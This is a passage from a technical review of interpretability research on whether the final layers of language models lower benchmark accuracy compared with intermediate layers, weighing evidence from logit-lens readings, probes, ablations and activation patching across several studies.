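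The definition of the earlier score is also uncertain. One table caption defines it as accuracy at the decision layer, and another as the average over that layer and all later ones. If the second is right, Llama's 0.41 on SuperGPQA includes the last layer's 0.32, so the other nine layers averaged 0.42. The drop from the peak to the final layer would be at least ten points rather than nine.

The number of options made little difference. With three, four or five options on QASC, Llama's accuracy rose by 15 or 16 points after the decision layer, and Qwen's changed by no more than two. Replacing the letter labels with Arabic numerals had a larger effect. It reduced Llama's gain from 15 points to three (0.68 to 0.71), mainly because accuracy at the decision layer was higher.

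### The same models after more fine-tuning

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal then trained Qwen and Llama further on separate questions from each set. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, in this case of rank 32, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. Training made one pass over 8,000 to 10,000 questions per set. The tables label the models "base" before this step, but they were already instruction-tuned. After LoRA, the accuracies at the decision layer and the last layer were:

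| Model | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.61 → 0.77 | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.31 → 0.40 |

After fine-tuning, Llama's nine-point fall on SuperGPQA became a nine-point rise, and Qwen's one-point rise became a three-point fall. These reversals suggest that neither model has a stable late drop on SuperGPQA. Llama's decision layer on that set also moved from 23 to 18, so its two comparisons start from different layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the decision layer as invariant to fine-tuning, but this holds only for the other seven combinations.

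The two models also differed in where the improvement appeared. On the three sets where Llama's decision layer stayed at 18, its final accuracy rose by three to six points, while its accuracy at layer 18 changed by between −5 and +2. Most of the improvement therefore appeared in the last 14 layers. In Qwen, almost all of the improvement on QASC and MMLU-Pro was present by layer 25. With 100 questions per set, shifts of this size could easily be chance, and they don't show which layers' weights changed most.

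### Base models

None of those experiments used a base model, and layer-by-layer lens accuracy for base models on MMLU, the science exam ARC or the maths set GSM8K is hard to find. One source is *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models with human brain activity as the models train. It applies the logit lens to every layer of three pretrained models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers: OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp.

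Their test sets were much larger, with 13,571 questions from MMLU and 7,778 from ARC, along with CommonsenseQA and a sentence-completion test called HellaSwag. Each prompt contained five worked examples. They scored a layer as correct only if its most probable token, out of the whole vocabulary, matched the right answer. This scoring can understate how well an earlier layer ranks the answer options.

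Nakagi and colleagues used the results to choose layers for the brain comparison. They chose the layers where accuracy had changed sharply during training, which were layers 22 to 32 in OLMo-2, 28 to 32 in OLMo-0724 and 20 to 32 in LLM-jp. All three ranges include the last layer. They published the layer-by-layer accuracies only as plots, and they don't mention a drop in the final layers. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since they were looking for changes over training and had no reason to comment on a dip of a few points between layers.

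*LayerSkip* (2024) presents a way to train models to give usable answers from earlier layers. For comparison, it also reports scores for four ordinary Llama models at the middle and last layers, using the same output matrix at both. The scores below are percentages, with the middle layer first.

| Base model | Layers compared | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 and 32 | 38.9 → 46.0 | 26.8 → 43.8 |
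| Llama 2 13B | 20 and 40 | 49.2 → 55.2 | 31.9 → 48.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 and 32 | 27.6 → 66.5 | 27.2 → 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 and 16 | 25.8 → 31.2 | 23.9 → 33.0 |

The last layer also beat the middle one on every other multiple-choice test in the comparison. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, Llama 2 13B scored 0.08% from its middle layer and 29.3% from its last. *LayerSkip* suggests that errors compound when an answer needs many tokens, and that choosing among thousands of possible tokens is harder than choosing among four. A middle layer can therefore rank answer letters fairly well but fail to write coherent text.

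Measuring only the middle and last layers of each model can't rule out a peak between them. Llama 2 13B scored only six points lower on MMLU at its middle layer than at its last, so a layer between them could have scored higher than both. Llama 3 8B gained 39 points after its middle layer, but it could also have peaked slightly before the last layer.

More recent results don't settle the question either. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested six models on 100 prompts each from MMLU and GSM8K. They let a model stop at an earlier layer whenever that layer's token scores were similar enough to the last layer's, and chose the required similarity so that accuracy would fall by no more than 5%. No model scored higher with early stopping than at full depth. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 0.38 instead of 0.41 on MMLU. But a layer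 whose top-scoring answer differed from the last layer's would often fail the similarity test, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding cases where an earlier layer gives the right answer and the last layer gives a wrong one.

Wei and colleagues also found that intermediate layers in newer models, including Llama 3 8B and several Qwen models, stay unlike the last layer for longer than in older models, then change sharply near the end. *LayerSkip* similarly found that Llama 3 8B's middle layer predicted ordinary text far worse than Llama 2 7B's. The logit lens is probably less accurate on the intermediate layers of these newer models, which would make a late drop harder to detect.

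The clearest accuracy drop in a base model is still the ten-point one that Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt measured in GPT-J. It appeared only when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels.

### Probe accuracy

Late drops appear more often with trained probes. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compares linear probes at each of a model's last 16 layers. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy peaked at 71.9% at the 15th layer from the end and was 66.5% at the last layer, a drop of 5.4 points. On ARC-Easy, it peaked at 73.8% at the 13th layer from the end and was 69.7% at the last, a drop of 4.1 points.

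Part of each drop comes from measuring from the best layer. The ARC-Easy scores are especially uneven. The layer right after the best one scored only 68.2%, less than the last layer. Comparing the first four of the 16 layers with the last four avoids this problem and still shows drops of just under four points on ARC-Challenge and about two on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Challenge, scores declined gradually over about ten layers.

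This pattern resembles the one in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, where probe accuracy peaked around the middle of the model or earlier. The peak came later in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, which used layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another for its main analysis. In all these cases, probe accuracy began to fall before the last fifth of the layers, so those layers can't account for the whole decline.

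The type of question may also matter. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a classifier trained on ARC-Challenge with vectors from different parts of a 32-layer model. On reasoning tasks, it averaged 75.6 with six layers from the middle third and 74.0 with all 32 layers. On factual tasks, it did better with all the layers, scoring 63.7 compared with 61.3 for the six. Most of that difference came from a single test, FACTOR-expert, where it scored 72.0 with all the layers and 64.4 with the six.

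If this holds more widely, late layers contain information about facts that is less available in the middle layers, while reasoning tasks gain little from the late layers. But the classifier that used all 32 layers also had more parameters to train, which could have lowered its score on the reasoning tasks. The figures also don't show how the last layer would perform by itself.

### A reported "late-layer collapse"

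*Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (Miyashita, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a general late drop. It reports a "late-layer collapse" in which accuracy fell by more than ten points from its peak in 7 of 10 conditions, with larger falls in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. The study's own figures do not support either claim well.

The task was to recognise category relations, such as the fact that an eagle is a bird. For each concept, Miyashita averaged a layer's vectors over the tokens of a short text about it, then used a trained projection to turn the average into a list of 2,048 ones and zeros. The idea is that a specific concept has all the features of its category and some of its own, so every 1 in the list for "bird" should also appear in the list for "eagle". If $a$ is the list for the specific concept and $b$ the list for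 the category, the test measures

$$\text{Inclusion}(A,B)=\frac{|a\odot b|}{|b|}$$

where $a\odot b$ keeps only the ones that the lists share and the vertical bars count them. A score of at least 0.7 is the main requirement for accepting the relation.

Miyashita trained the projection on 42 relations and tested it on 15 new pairs, nine true and six false. Each test pair accounts for 6.67 percentage points of accuracy, so a ten-point difference is one and a half pairs. Accepting every pair as true would give 60% accuracy. The projection has about seven million weights for the Qwen model, so the result of training it on 42 examples depends heavily on chance.

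For the ten conditions, Miyashita tested five models, each with and without a prompt asking for formal category relations. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), and mpnet, which turns sentences into vectors and does not write text.

| Model | Prompt | Selected layer (%) | Last layer (%) | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
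| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned | yes | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned | no | 53.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Gemma-2, base | yes | 53.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Gemma-2, base | no | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | yes | 86.7 | 73.3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | no | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, base | yes | 73.3 | 60.0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, base | no | 53.3 | 40.0 | 2 |
| mpnet | yes | 86.7 | 60.0 | 4 |
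| mpnet | no | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by more than ten points in four conditions, and the largest fall was in mpnet. Accuracy did not fall in Gemma-2. In half of the conditions, even the selected layer did no better than accepting every pair.

The way Miyashita chose the earlier layer might explain the different counts. Miyashita selected the layer with the highest score on a separate measure of logical consistency, and another layer may have been more accurate. Measured from the most accurate layer, seven conditions might show falls of more than ten points. But Miyashita also writes that the selected layer consistently has the highest accuracy. If so, the count of seven must be wrong.

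The losses in the base and instruction-tuned models differed by only one pair. Neither version of Gemma-2 lost any accuracy. Both versions of Qwen2.5 lost two pairs with the prompt. Without it, the base model lost two and the instruction-tuned model lost one. This is too little evidence to conclude that instruction tuning protects a model against a late drop, or that pretraining causes one.

### Text embeddings

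Skean and colleagues used 32 embedding tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which involve classifying texts, grouping similar ones or ranking search results. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The 2% to 16% advantage for intermediate layers appeared across these architectures.

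To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues measured how much each layer compresses its input. They put the vectors for a prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$ and calculated the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which show how much of the variation lies along each direction. In its simplest form, their measure is the entropy of those shares:

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

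Entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In models that predict the next token, entropy fell in the middle layers and then rose. Skean and colleagues argue that the best layers discard irrelevant detail while keeping the information needed for a task, whereas the last layer may be too specialised for the pretraining task.

The dip in entropy can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also gave better embeddings than its last layer, even though its entropy changed much less from layer to layer. Specialisation in next-token prediction can't explain BERT's result either, because BERT, unlike the other models, learns to fill in missing words. Specialisation in that task might explain it.

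## When does a model reach the right answer and then replace it?

Researchers have reported that later layers override correct intermediate answers in classification with misleading examples, in counting, and in factual questions. Reading each layer with a lens shows where the answer changes, but not which component changes it. To identify the component, researchers may ablate candidates, by removing their output or replacing it with an average, and see whether the right answer returns. They may also use activation patching, which copies activations from a run where the model succeeds into a run where it fails.

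### Examples with wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues did the earliest of these studies. They found that GPT-J's later layers lowered its accuracy by ten points when the worked examples in the prompt had wrong labels. The labels were wrong in a consistent way, so in one prompt every sports article might have the label "Business". With 40 such examples, accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower when the labels were chosen at random, and 12 points lower when half the examples were mislabelled.

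GPT-J was copying the pattern in the prompt. On tasks with more than two labels, it became about twice as likely to choose the label that the wrong examples implied. This could be a sensible response, since the prompt in effect redefined the labels. To test whether the original meanings still mattered, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a task about film reviews. Intermediate layers beat chance with the original labels but not with the letters, so their answers depended on what the labels normally mean.

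In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies began to diverge between layers 13 and 14, near the middle of the 28-layer model and well before the last fifth.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. To find the responsible components, Halawi and colleagues removed one or both parts from every layer after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on prompts with wrong labels. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

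| Model | Nothing removed | Later attention removed | Later feed-forward networks removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing attention alone had almost the same effect as removing both parts. This pattern was weaker in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, no removal changed accuracy by more than a point, so the evidence about attention comes mainly from GPT-J.

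Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the tokens with high weights. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some heads find earlier examples of the same class as the new item and copy their labels. They called these false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue repeated patterns in text. To find them, they scored each head by

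$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the weight that the head gives to the label of example $i$ and $K$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that gives a total weight of 0.5 to labels from the same class and 0.2 to the others scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4.

They chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then removed those heads and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, and it lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, while the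 average difference for random sets of five heads was −0.04.

This is good causal evidence, because the heads were chosen using one task and removing them helped on others. But more than half of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues point out that they may have missed some components, and that zeroing a head's output can itself harm the model by giving later layers unfamiliar vectors. The effect was smaller, at 15.1% of the gap, when only half of the examples had wrong labels.

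The override also depended on the wording of the prompt. For one dataset of film reviews, Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats with wrong labels. Accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them. Four did not show this pattern, and the last performed poorly throughout.

### Examples that all have the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used a more extreme misleading prompt. Each prompt contained eight short descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model was correct if it gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat". Across six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was between 0% and 12%. In the control, which used a balanced set of correct labels, accuracy was between 51% and 86%.

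Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, lens accuracy was close to 100% with both kinds of prompt. It fell to 0% by layer 14 with the misleading labels, and to 49% with the balanced labels. Liu interprets this as the model computing the correct answer and then overriding it in the upper layers.

The fall in the control is a problem for that interpretation. With two possible answers, 49% is about what guessing would give. About half of the fall in the later layers occurred even when the examples were correct, so the misleading labels can explain only the other half.

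The figures also come only from descriptions of dogs. If the lens at layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" whatever the description, it would score 100% under both prompts even if the model had not recognised the animal. Liu argues that comparing the two prompts controls for any bias in the lens, since both use the same lens and target word. That is true of the difference between the prompts, but a bias towards "dog" would still produce the peak they share. Lens accuracy on descriptions of cats would show whether the lens has this bias. Liu tested the reverse case, with "dog" labels and descriptions of cats, but reported only the models' final answers.

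The control's accuracy could also have fallen because of the order of the examples. In another of Liu's tests, one correct example among seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. In a shuffled, balanced prompt, the last label is "cat" about half the time. If the model tends to copy the last label, it will identify about half of the dogs, and its accuracy will vary widely from one order to the next. Llama-3.2-1B's final accuracy in the main comparison, 51% ± 39, is consistent with this. In that case, the later layers would be replacing correct answers in the control too, because they copy a recent label, even though every label is correct.

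Liu also used activation patching, copying attention outputs from the balanced prompt into the misleading one. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together closed 89.2% of the gap in the probability of "dog". The most effective single layer, 14, closed only 6.7%. Layers 7, 9 and 10 come before or within the stretch where the lens already gave "dog" almost every time, so the labels affect the computation before any override appears in the lens output. The gap is measured against the control, so closing it completely would only bring the model to the control's accuracy, which is about chance.

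In Pythia-1B, patching three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443, which shows that attention carries the influence of the labels. But removing the heads that seemed most responsible left the probability near zero and also made the control worse. Halawi and colleagues had partly restored the answer in GPT-J by removing heads, but Liu did not find heads that do this in Pythia-1B.

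Liu considers the two effects different. When the eight labels came from a set of five nonsense words, four models gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain this because the prompt contains no single label to copy. But a head can give weight to several labels at once and raise the probability of each, so the result doesn't rule out a similar mechanism.

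### Counting letters

Two studies report that late layers replace the right number in counting tasks, even though the prompts aren't misleading. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They used 10,000 prompts, split equally among answers of 1, 2 and 3, and tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B chose the three numbers about equally often.

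Linear probes did much better, finding the correct count more than 80% of the time at the last token of the word in most layers. The limits described earlier still apply, but Datta and colleagues kept the test words separate from the training words, so the probes could not have memorised the counts. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Some of the information therefore failed to reach that position, which a late override would not explain.

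To look for an override, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens between the components of each layer and measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In the paper's terms, a component that widens the gap suppresses the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's feed-forward network widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9, and the last layer's feed-forward network by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network caused almost all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

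These figures average about 100 prompts that Datta and colleagues selected because the final answer was wrong, so the wrong number must be ahead at the end on every prompt. If the earlier layers scored 1, 2 and 3 about equally, the gap would start near zero and widen in later layers, even though the correct number had never led. To show an override, one would need to know the share of these prompts on which the correct number ranked first at an earlier layer.

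The gap can also widen while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose a late layer shifts probability toward numbers, so that "1" rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the correct "2" rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25, but the layer hasn't suppressed "2". This may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues write that its last layer raised the probability of the usual answer by about 30%, and that the layer's two parts together widened the gap by 17 points. If both figures are percentage points, the probability of the correct answer rose by about 13 points.

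Datta and colleagues did not remove the components they hold responsible. Their supporting evidence comes from activation patching. When they replaced the output of one head in Qwen2.5-3B with its output from a different, clean prompt, the answer consistently got worse. They describe this head as being in the final layer but label it as layer 32, and the model has 36 layers. The lens results are compatible with late suppression but don't establish it. They do show that the gap also widens late in base models, so the widening doesn't require post-training.

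### Counting repeated words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models a list such as "apple apple apple" and asked how many times the word appeared. For a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered correctly.

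At the layers where the wrong number took over, probes still predicted the correct count with an R² of 0.95 or more in all three failing models. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that a feed-forward network, 85% to 93% of the way through the model, overwrites it. But the probes used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and each extra word also made the prompt one token longer. A probe that detected the prompt's length would predict the count equally well. Adding irrelevant words elsewhere in the prompt would show whether the probes detect the count or the length.

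The logit lens doesn't show the correct count being overwritten in Llama-3.2-1B. For a list of ten words, the leading number was 12 just before the feed-forward network in layer 14 and 8 just after it, so one wrong answer replaced another. The leading number before that layer was also 12 for every other list length Venkatesh tested, from 7 to 15.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the lens gave the correct answer for a list of ten words, 10, at layers 24 and 25, and then the feed-forward network in layer 26 changed it to 14. The results for other list lengths make this look less like an override. The table shows the leading number before and after that network, followed by the model's output when Venkatesh set the network's output to zero or replaced it with an average.

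| Words in the list | Before the network | After the network | Output with the network zeroed | Output with an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

Before layer 26, the lens gave 10 whether the list had 10, 11 or 12 words, so it was right only for the 10-word list. That answer could be a rough estimate or a common default.

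The interventions show that the network contributes to the answer 14. Both ablations raised the logit of the correct number relative to the wrong one at every list length, but they corrected only one output for lists of ten or more words. That correction came from replacing the network's output with an average, which gave 11 for a list of 11 words. The average was taken from prompts with ten different words, which this model also answers with 11, so the replacement may have pushed the model towards that number. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, removing the suspected network never corrected a wrong answer. It changed the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words, and from a correct 8 to 7 for a list of eight words.

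Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made Llama-3.2-3B count ten words correctly. The network in layer 26 then favoured the correct number over 14, instead of the reverse. The separators must therefore change the vectors before they reach layer 26, so the problem starts in an earlier layer.

### Factual questions

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied a more ordinary kind of failure, in which the prompt contains nothing misleading. It tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six of them base models. Each model was asked 500 short questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, with three worked examples in the prompt. The models gave fully correct answers to only 14% to 28% of the questions.

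For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson checked whether they could read the correct answer from layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model. They compared the answer's first token with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces. A failure counted as readable if the correct token's highest score across these layers was above every decoy's highest score.

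By this test, 23% to 42% of failures were readable with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with a version of the tuned lens, and 27% to 31% with a trained probe. With a probe trained on randomly chosen answers, the figure was 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys. The failures that were readable often differed between the three methods, and only 10% to 16% were readable with all three.

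So the intermediate layers do contain some information about answers that the models fail to give. But outscoring eight decoys is much easier than ranking first in the whole vocabulary, and the answer and the decoys can get their highest scores at different layers. Even when the correct answer can be read from the intermediate layers, it may never have ranked first, so the model didn't necessarily replace it.

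Ruscio and Thompson explain the failures by the margin at the last layer,

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of the correct token and $z_b$ is that of its strongest competitor. To test how much the correct token's own support matters, they edited the model's last vector $h$, after normalisation:

$$h' = h + (T - h\cdot u_a)\,u_a$$

Here $u_a$ is the unit vector in the correct token's unembedding direction, and $h\cdot u_a$ is the component of $h$ in that direction. The edit sets this component to $T$, its median among questions that the model answered correctly.

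Raising the correct token's support made it rank first in 83% to 92% of failures. Random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Reducing the competitor's support to its usual level in successful answers worked in only 3% to 8%. In five newer Qwen3 base models, raising the correct token's support worked less often, from 47% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest.

The edit pushes the vector towards the correct token, which the experimenter supplies, so these rates don't measure how often the model already had the answer. The same edit might work for most of the plausible wrong tokens too. If it were recovering an answer the model already had, it should work best on readable failures. But when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar starting margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. They treat this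 comparison as provisional because repeated questions may have led to some mismatched records.

Getting the first token right was also not enough for most questions. When the models continued writing after the edit, only 31% to 38% of the failures became fully correct answers.

Ruscio and Thompson also examined whether the wrong tokens had an advantage because they were common. When tokens were scored using only the average last-layer vector, the wrong token scored higher than the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures, and these scores tended to be higher for frequent tokens. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures, so a preference for common words can't explain most of them.

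Another experiment helps locate where the failures begin. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another, giving 18 to 45 pairs per model. They took the vector at the answer position three-quarters of the way through the layers in the successful run, copied it into the failed run, and let the remaining layers run normally. The correct token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a different question.

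The last quarter of the model could therefore produce the right answer in most of these cases if it received the right vector. For these pairs, much of the difference between success and failure arose before the last layers. Those layers still matter, since copying only their feed-forward outputs from the successful run corrected 50% to 90% of the failures. Copying outputs from the middle of the model corrected 39% to 74%, though this involved as many components as the last quarter's attention and feed-forward networks combined.

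An earlier version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* attributed the effect to late layers and divided the models into those said to give the correct token too little support and those said to give its competitor too much. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that division after finding that their code had normalised the last layer's vector twice. With the faulty vectors, the top token matched the model's own top token in only 16% to 88% of the cases they checked, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%.

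The match had been worst in Qwen2.5-3B, at 16%. The earlier version reported that raising the correct token's support almost never changed this model's answer, but in the corrected version it changed the answer in 91% of failures. The prompts and the selection of failures also changed, so the coding error may not explain the whole difference. The claim about late layers had a separate weakness, because the earlier version estimated each component's effect by adding up contributions, without running the rest of the model. When Ruscio and Thompson ran the remaining layers, they found that middle components could also restore the answer.

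### Causes and correlations

To show that a suspected component overrides the correct answer, a researcher would have to find questions on which that answer ranks first at an intermediate layer, remove the component, and show that the answer returns. They would also have to count the answers that the removal makes wrong. Halawi and colleagues come closest to this. They measured a fall in lens accuracy, partly reversed it by removing five attention heads, and checked how the removal affected performance on prompts with correct labels.

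Venkatesh's ablations show that particular feed-forward networks help produce particular wrong numbers, but they do not show that a correct count came first. Liu's patching shows that attention transmits the effect of misleading labels, but it does not localize that effect to the layers where the lens reading changes. Ruscio and Thompson give causal evidence about why a model answers a question in one format but not another, and much of it points to a stage before the last quarter of the model. The evidence from Datta and colleagues is mostly correlational.

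Even if models clearly replace right answers when the prompt is misleading, this might not affect an ordinary benchmark, because copying labels from the examples can help when the labels are right. Halawi and colleagues write that models tend to lose accuracy in later layers even with correct examples, and that stopping at the layer where accuracy with correct examples diverges from accuracy with incorrect ones helps on most datasets. However, their averages for three models don't show a general gain. With correct labels, removing all the later layers changed accuracy by −0.5 points in GPT2-XL, −1.5 in GPT-J and +0.5 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 points on each accuracy.

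In letter-counting tasks, models don't see the individual letters because they receive words as tokens. When they can't count, they may default to a particular number. The closest equivalent on a multiple-choice exam would be a preference for one option letter, which would replace some correct answers but also fix some wrong ones.

PopQA is much closer to an ordinary benchmark, but Ruscio and Thompson looked for readable answers only among the questions that the models got wrong. If late layers spoiled 10 answers out of 100 and corrected 25, accuracy would rise by 15 points, but a study of failures would include only the 10 spoiled answers. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments, accuracy usually rose after the decision layer, so the later layers usually corrected more answers than they spoiled.

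## Why would pretraining produce layers that lower benchmark accuracy?

Pretraining adjusts every layer to improve the last layer's prediction of the next token, and on ordinary text the predictions improve all the way to the last layer. Late layers might still lower accuracy on questions by moving probability towards common words, reducing the model's confidence, or specialising in the next token and discarding wider meaning. Any of these could affect ordinary questions, whereas the overrides described earlier mostly depended on a misleading prompt or a particular task.

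### Next-token prediction improves up to the last layer

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured how well each layer's vectors predict the next token. At every layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the token's index, which is its number in the vocabulary. They then calculated the share of the variation that the regression failed to explain, called the prediction residual:

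$$\text{PR} = \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x})^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x$ is the index of the actual next token, $\hat{x}$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{x}$ is the average index. In GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi models, and in two families that aren't transformers, the residual shrank by roughly the same factor $\rho$ at each layer:

$$\text{PR}_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\text{PR}_1$$

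The logarithm of the residual fell almost linearly with depth. In GPT-1, $\rho$ was about 0.993, so the total reduction over its 12 layers was only about 7%.

Training produces the accuracy drop in the final layers. In Pythia-1B, the drop appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. It also depends on the training task. BERT showed a noisy version of the drop when filling in missing words, the task it was trained on, but not when predicting the next token.

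The regression behind the law predicts the next token's index, which is an arbitrary label, so the law does not mean that every layer adds the same number of correct predictions. If the next token has index 500, a regression that predicts 502 scores almost perfectly, even though token 502 may be an unrelated word. In many vocabularies, common tokens have low indices, so the regression may partly predict how common the next token is.

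Peter Balogh's *Darkness Visible* gives accuracies for GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. The last column shows the share of tokens that the tuned lens first predicted correctly at each layer.

| Layer | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) | First correct here (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
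| 4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 3.0 |

The last layer adds 4.6 points with the logit lens but only 1.7 with the tuned lens, so some of the larger gain probably arises because the logit lens decodes layer 10 poorly.

The table also shows that some predictions get worse while the average improves. The tuned lens was wrong at every layer for 53% of tokens and right at the last layer for 39%. For the remaining 8% or so, an earlier layer was right and the last one was wrong. Many of these earlier predictions may have been right by chance, since early layers might predict a common word whatever the context. But layer 11 was the first correct layer for 3.0% of tokens, and total accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so at least 1.3%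 of tokens must have gone from right at layer 10 to wrong at layer 11.

In ordinary text, the last layer corrects more predictions than it spoils, but a benchmark could still consist largely of the kind of token whose predictions it spoils.

### Probability moves from the answer to common words

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the last layer lowers the probability of correct factual answers. They gave GPT-2 Small 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made from 15 countries and 15 sentence templates. Using the logit lens, they saw the country's name become probable at layer 9 and the capital overtake it at layer 10. The capital's probability then fell in layer 11, the last layer.

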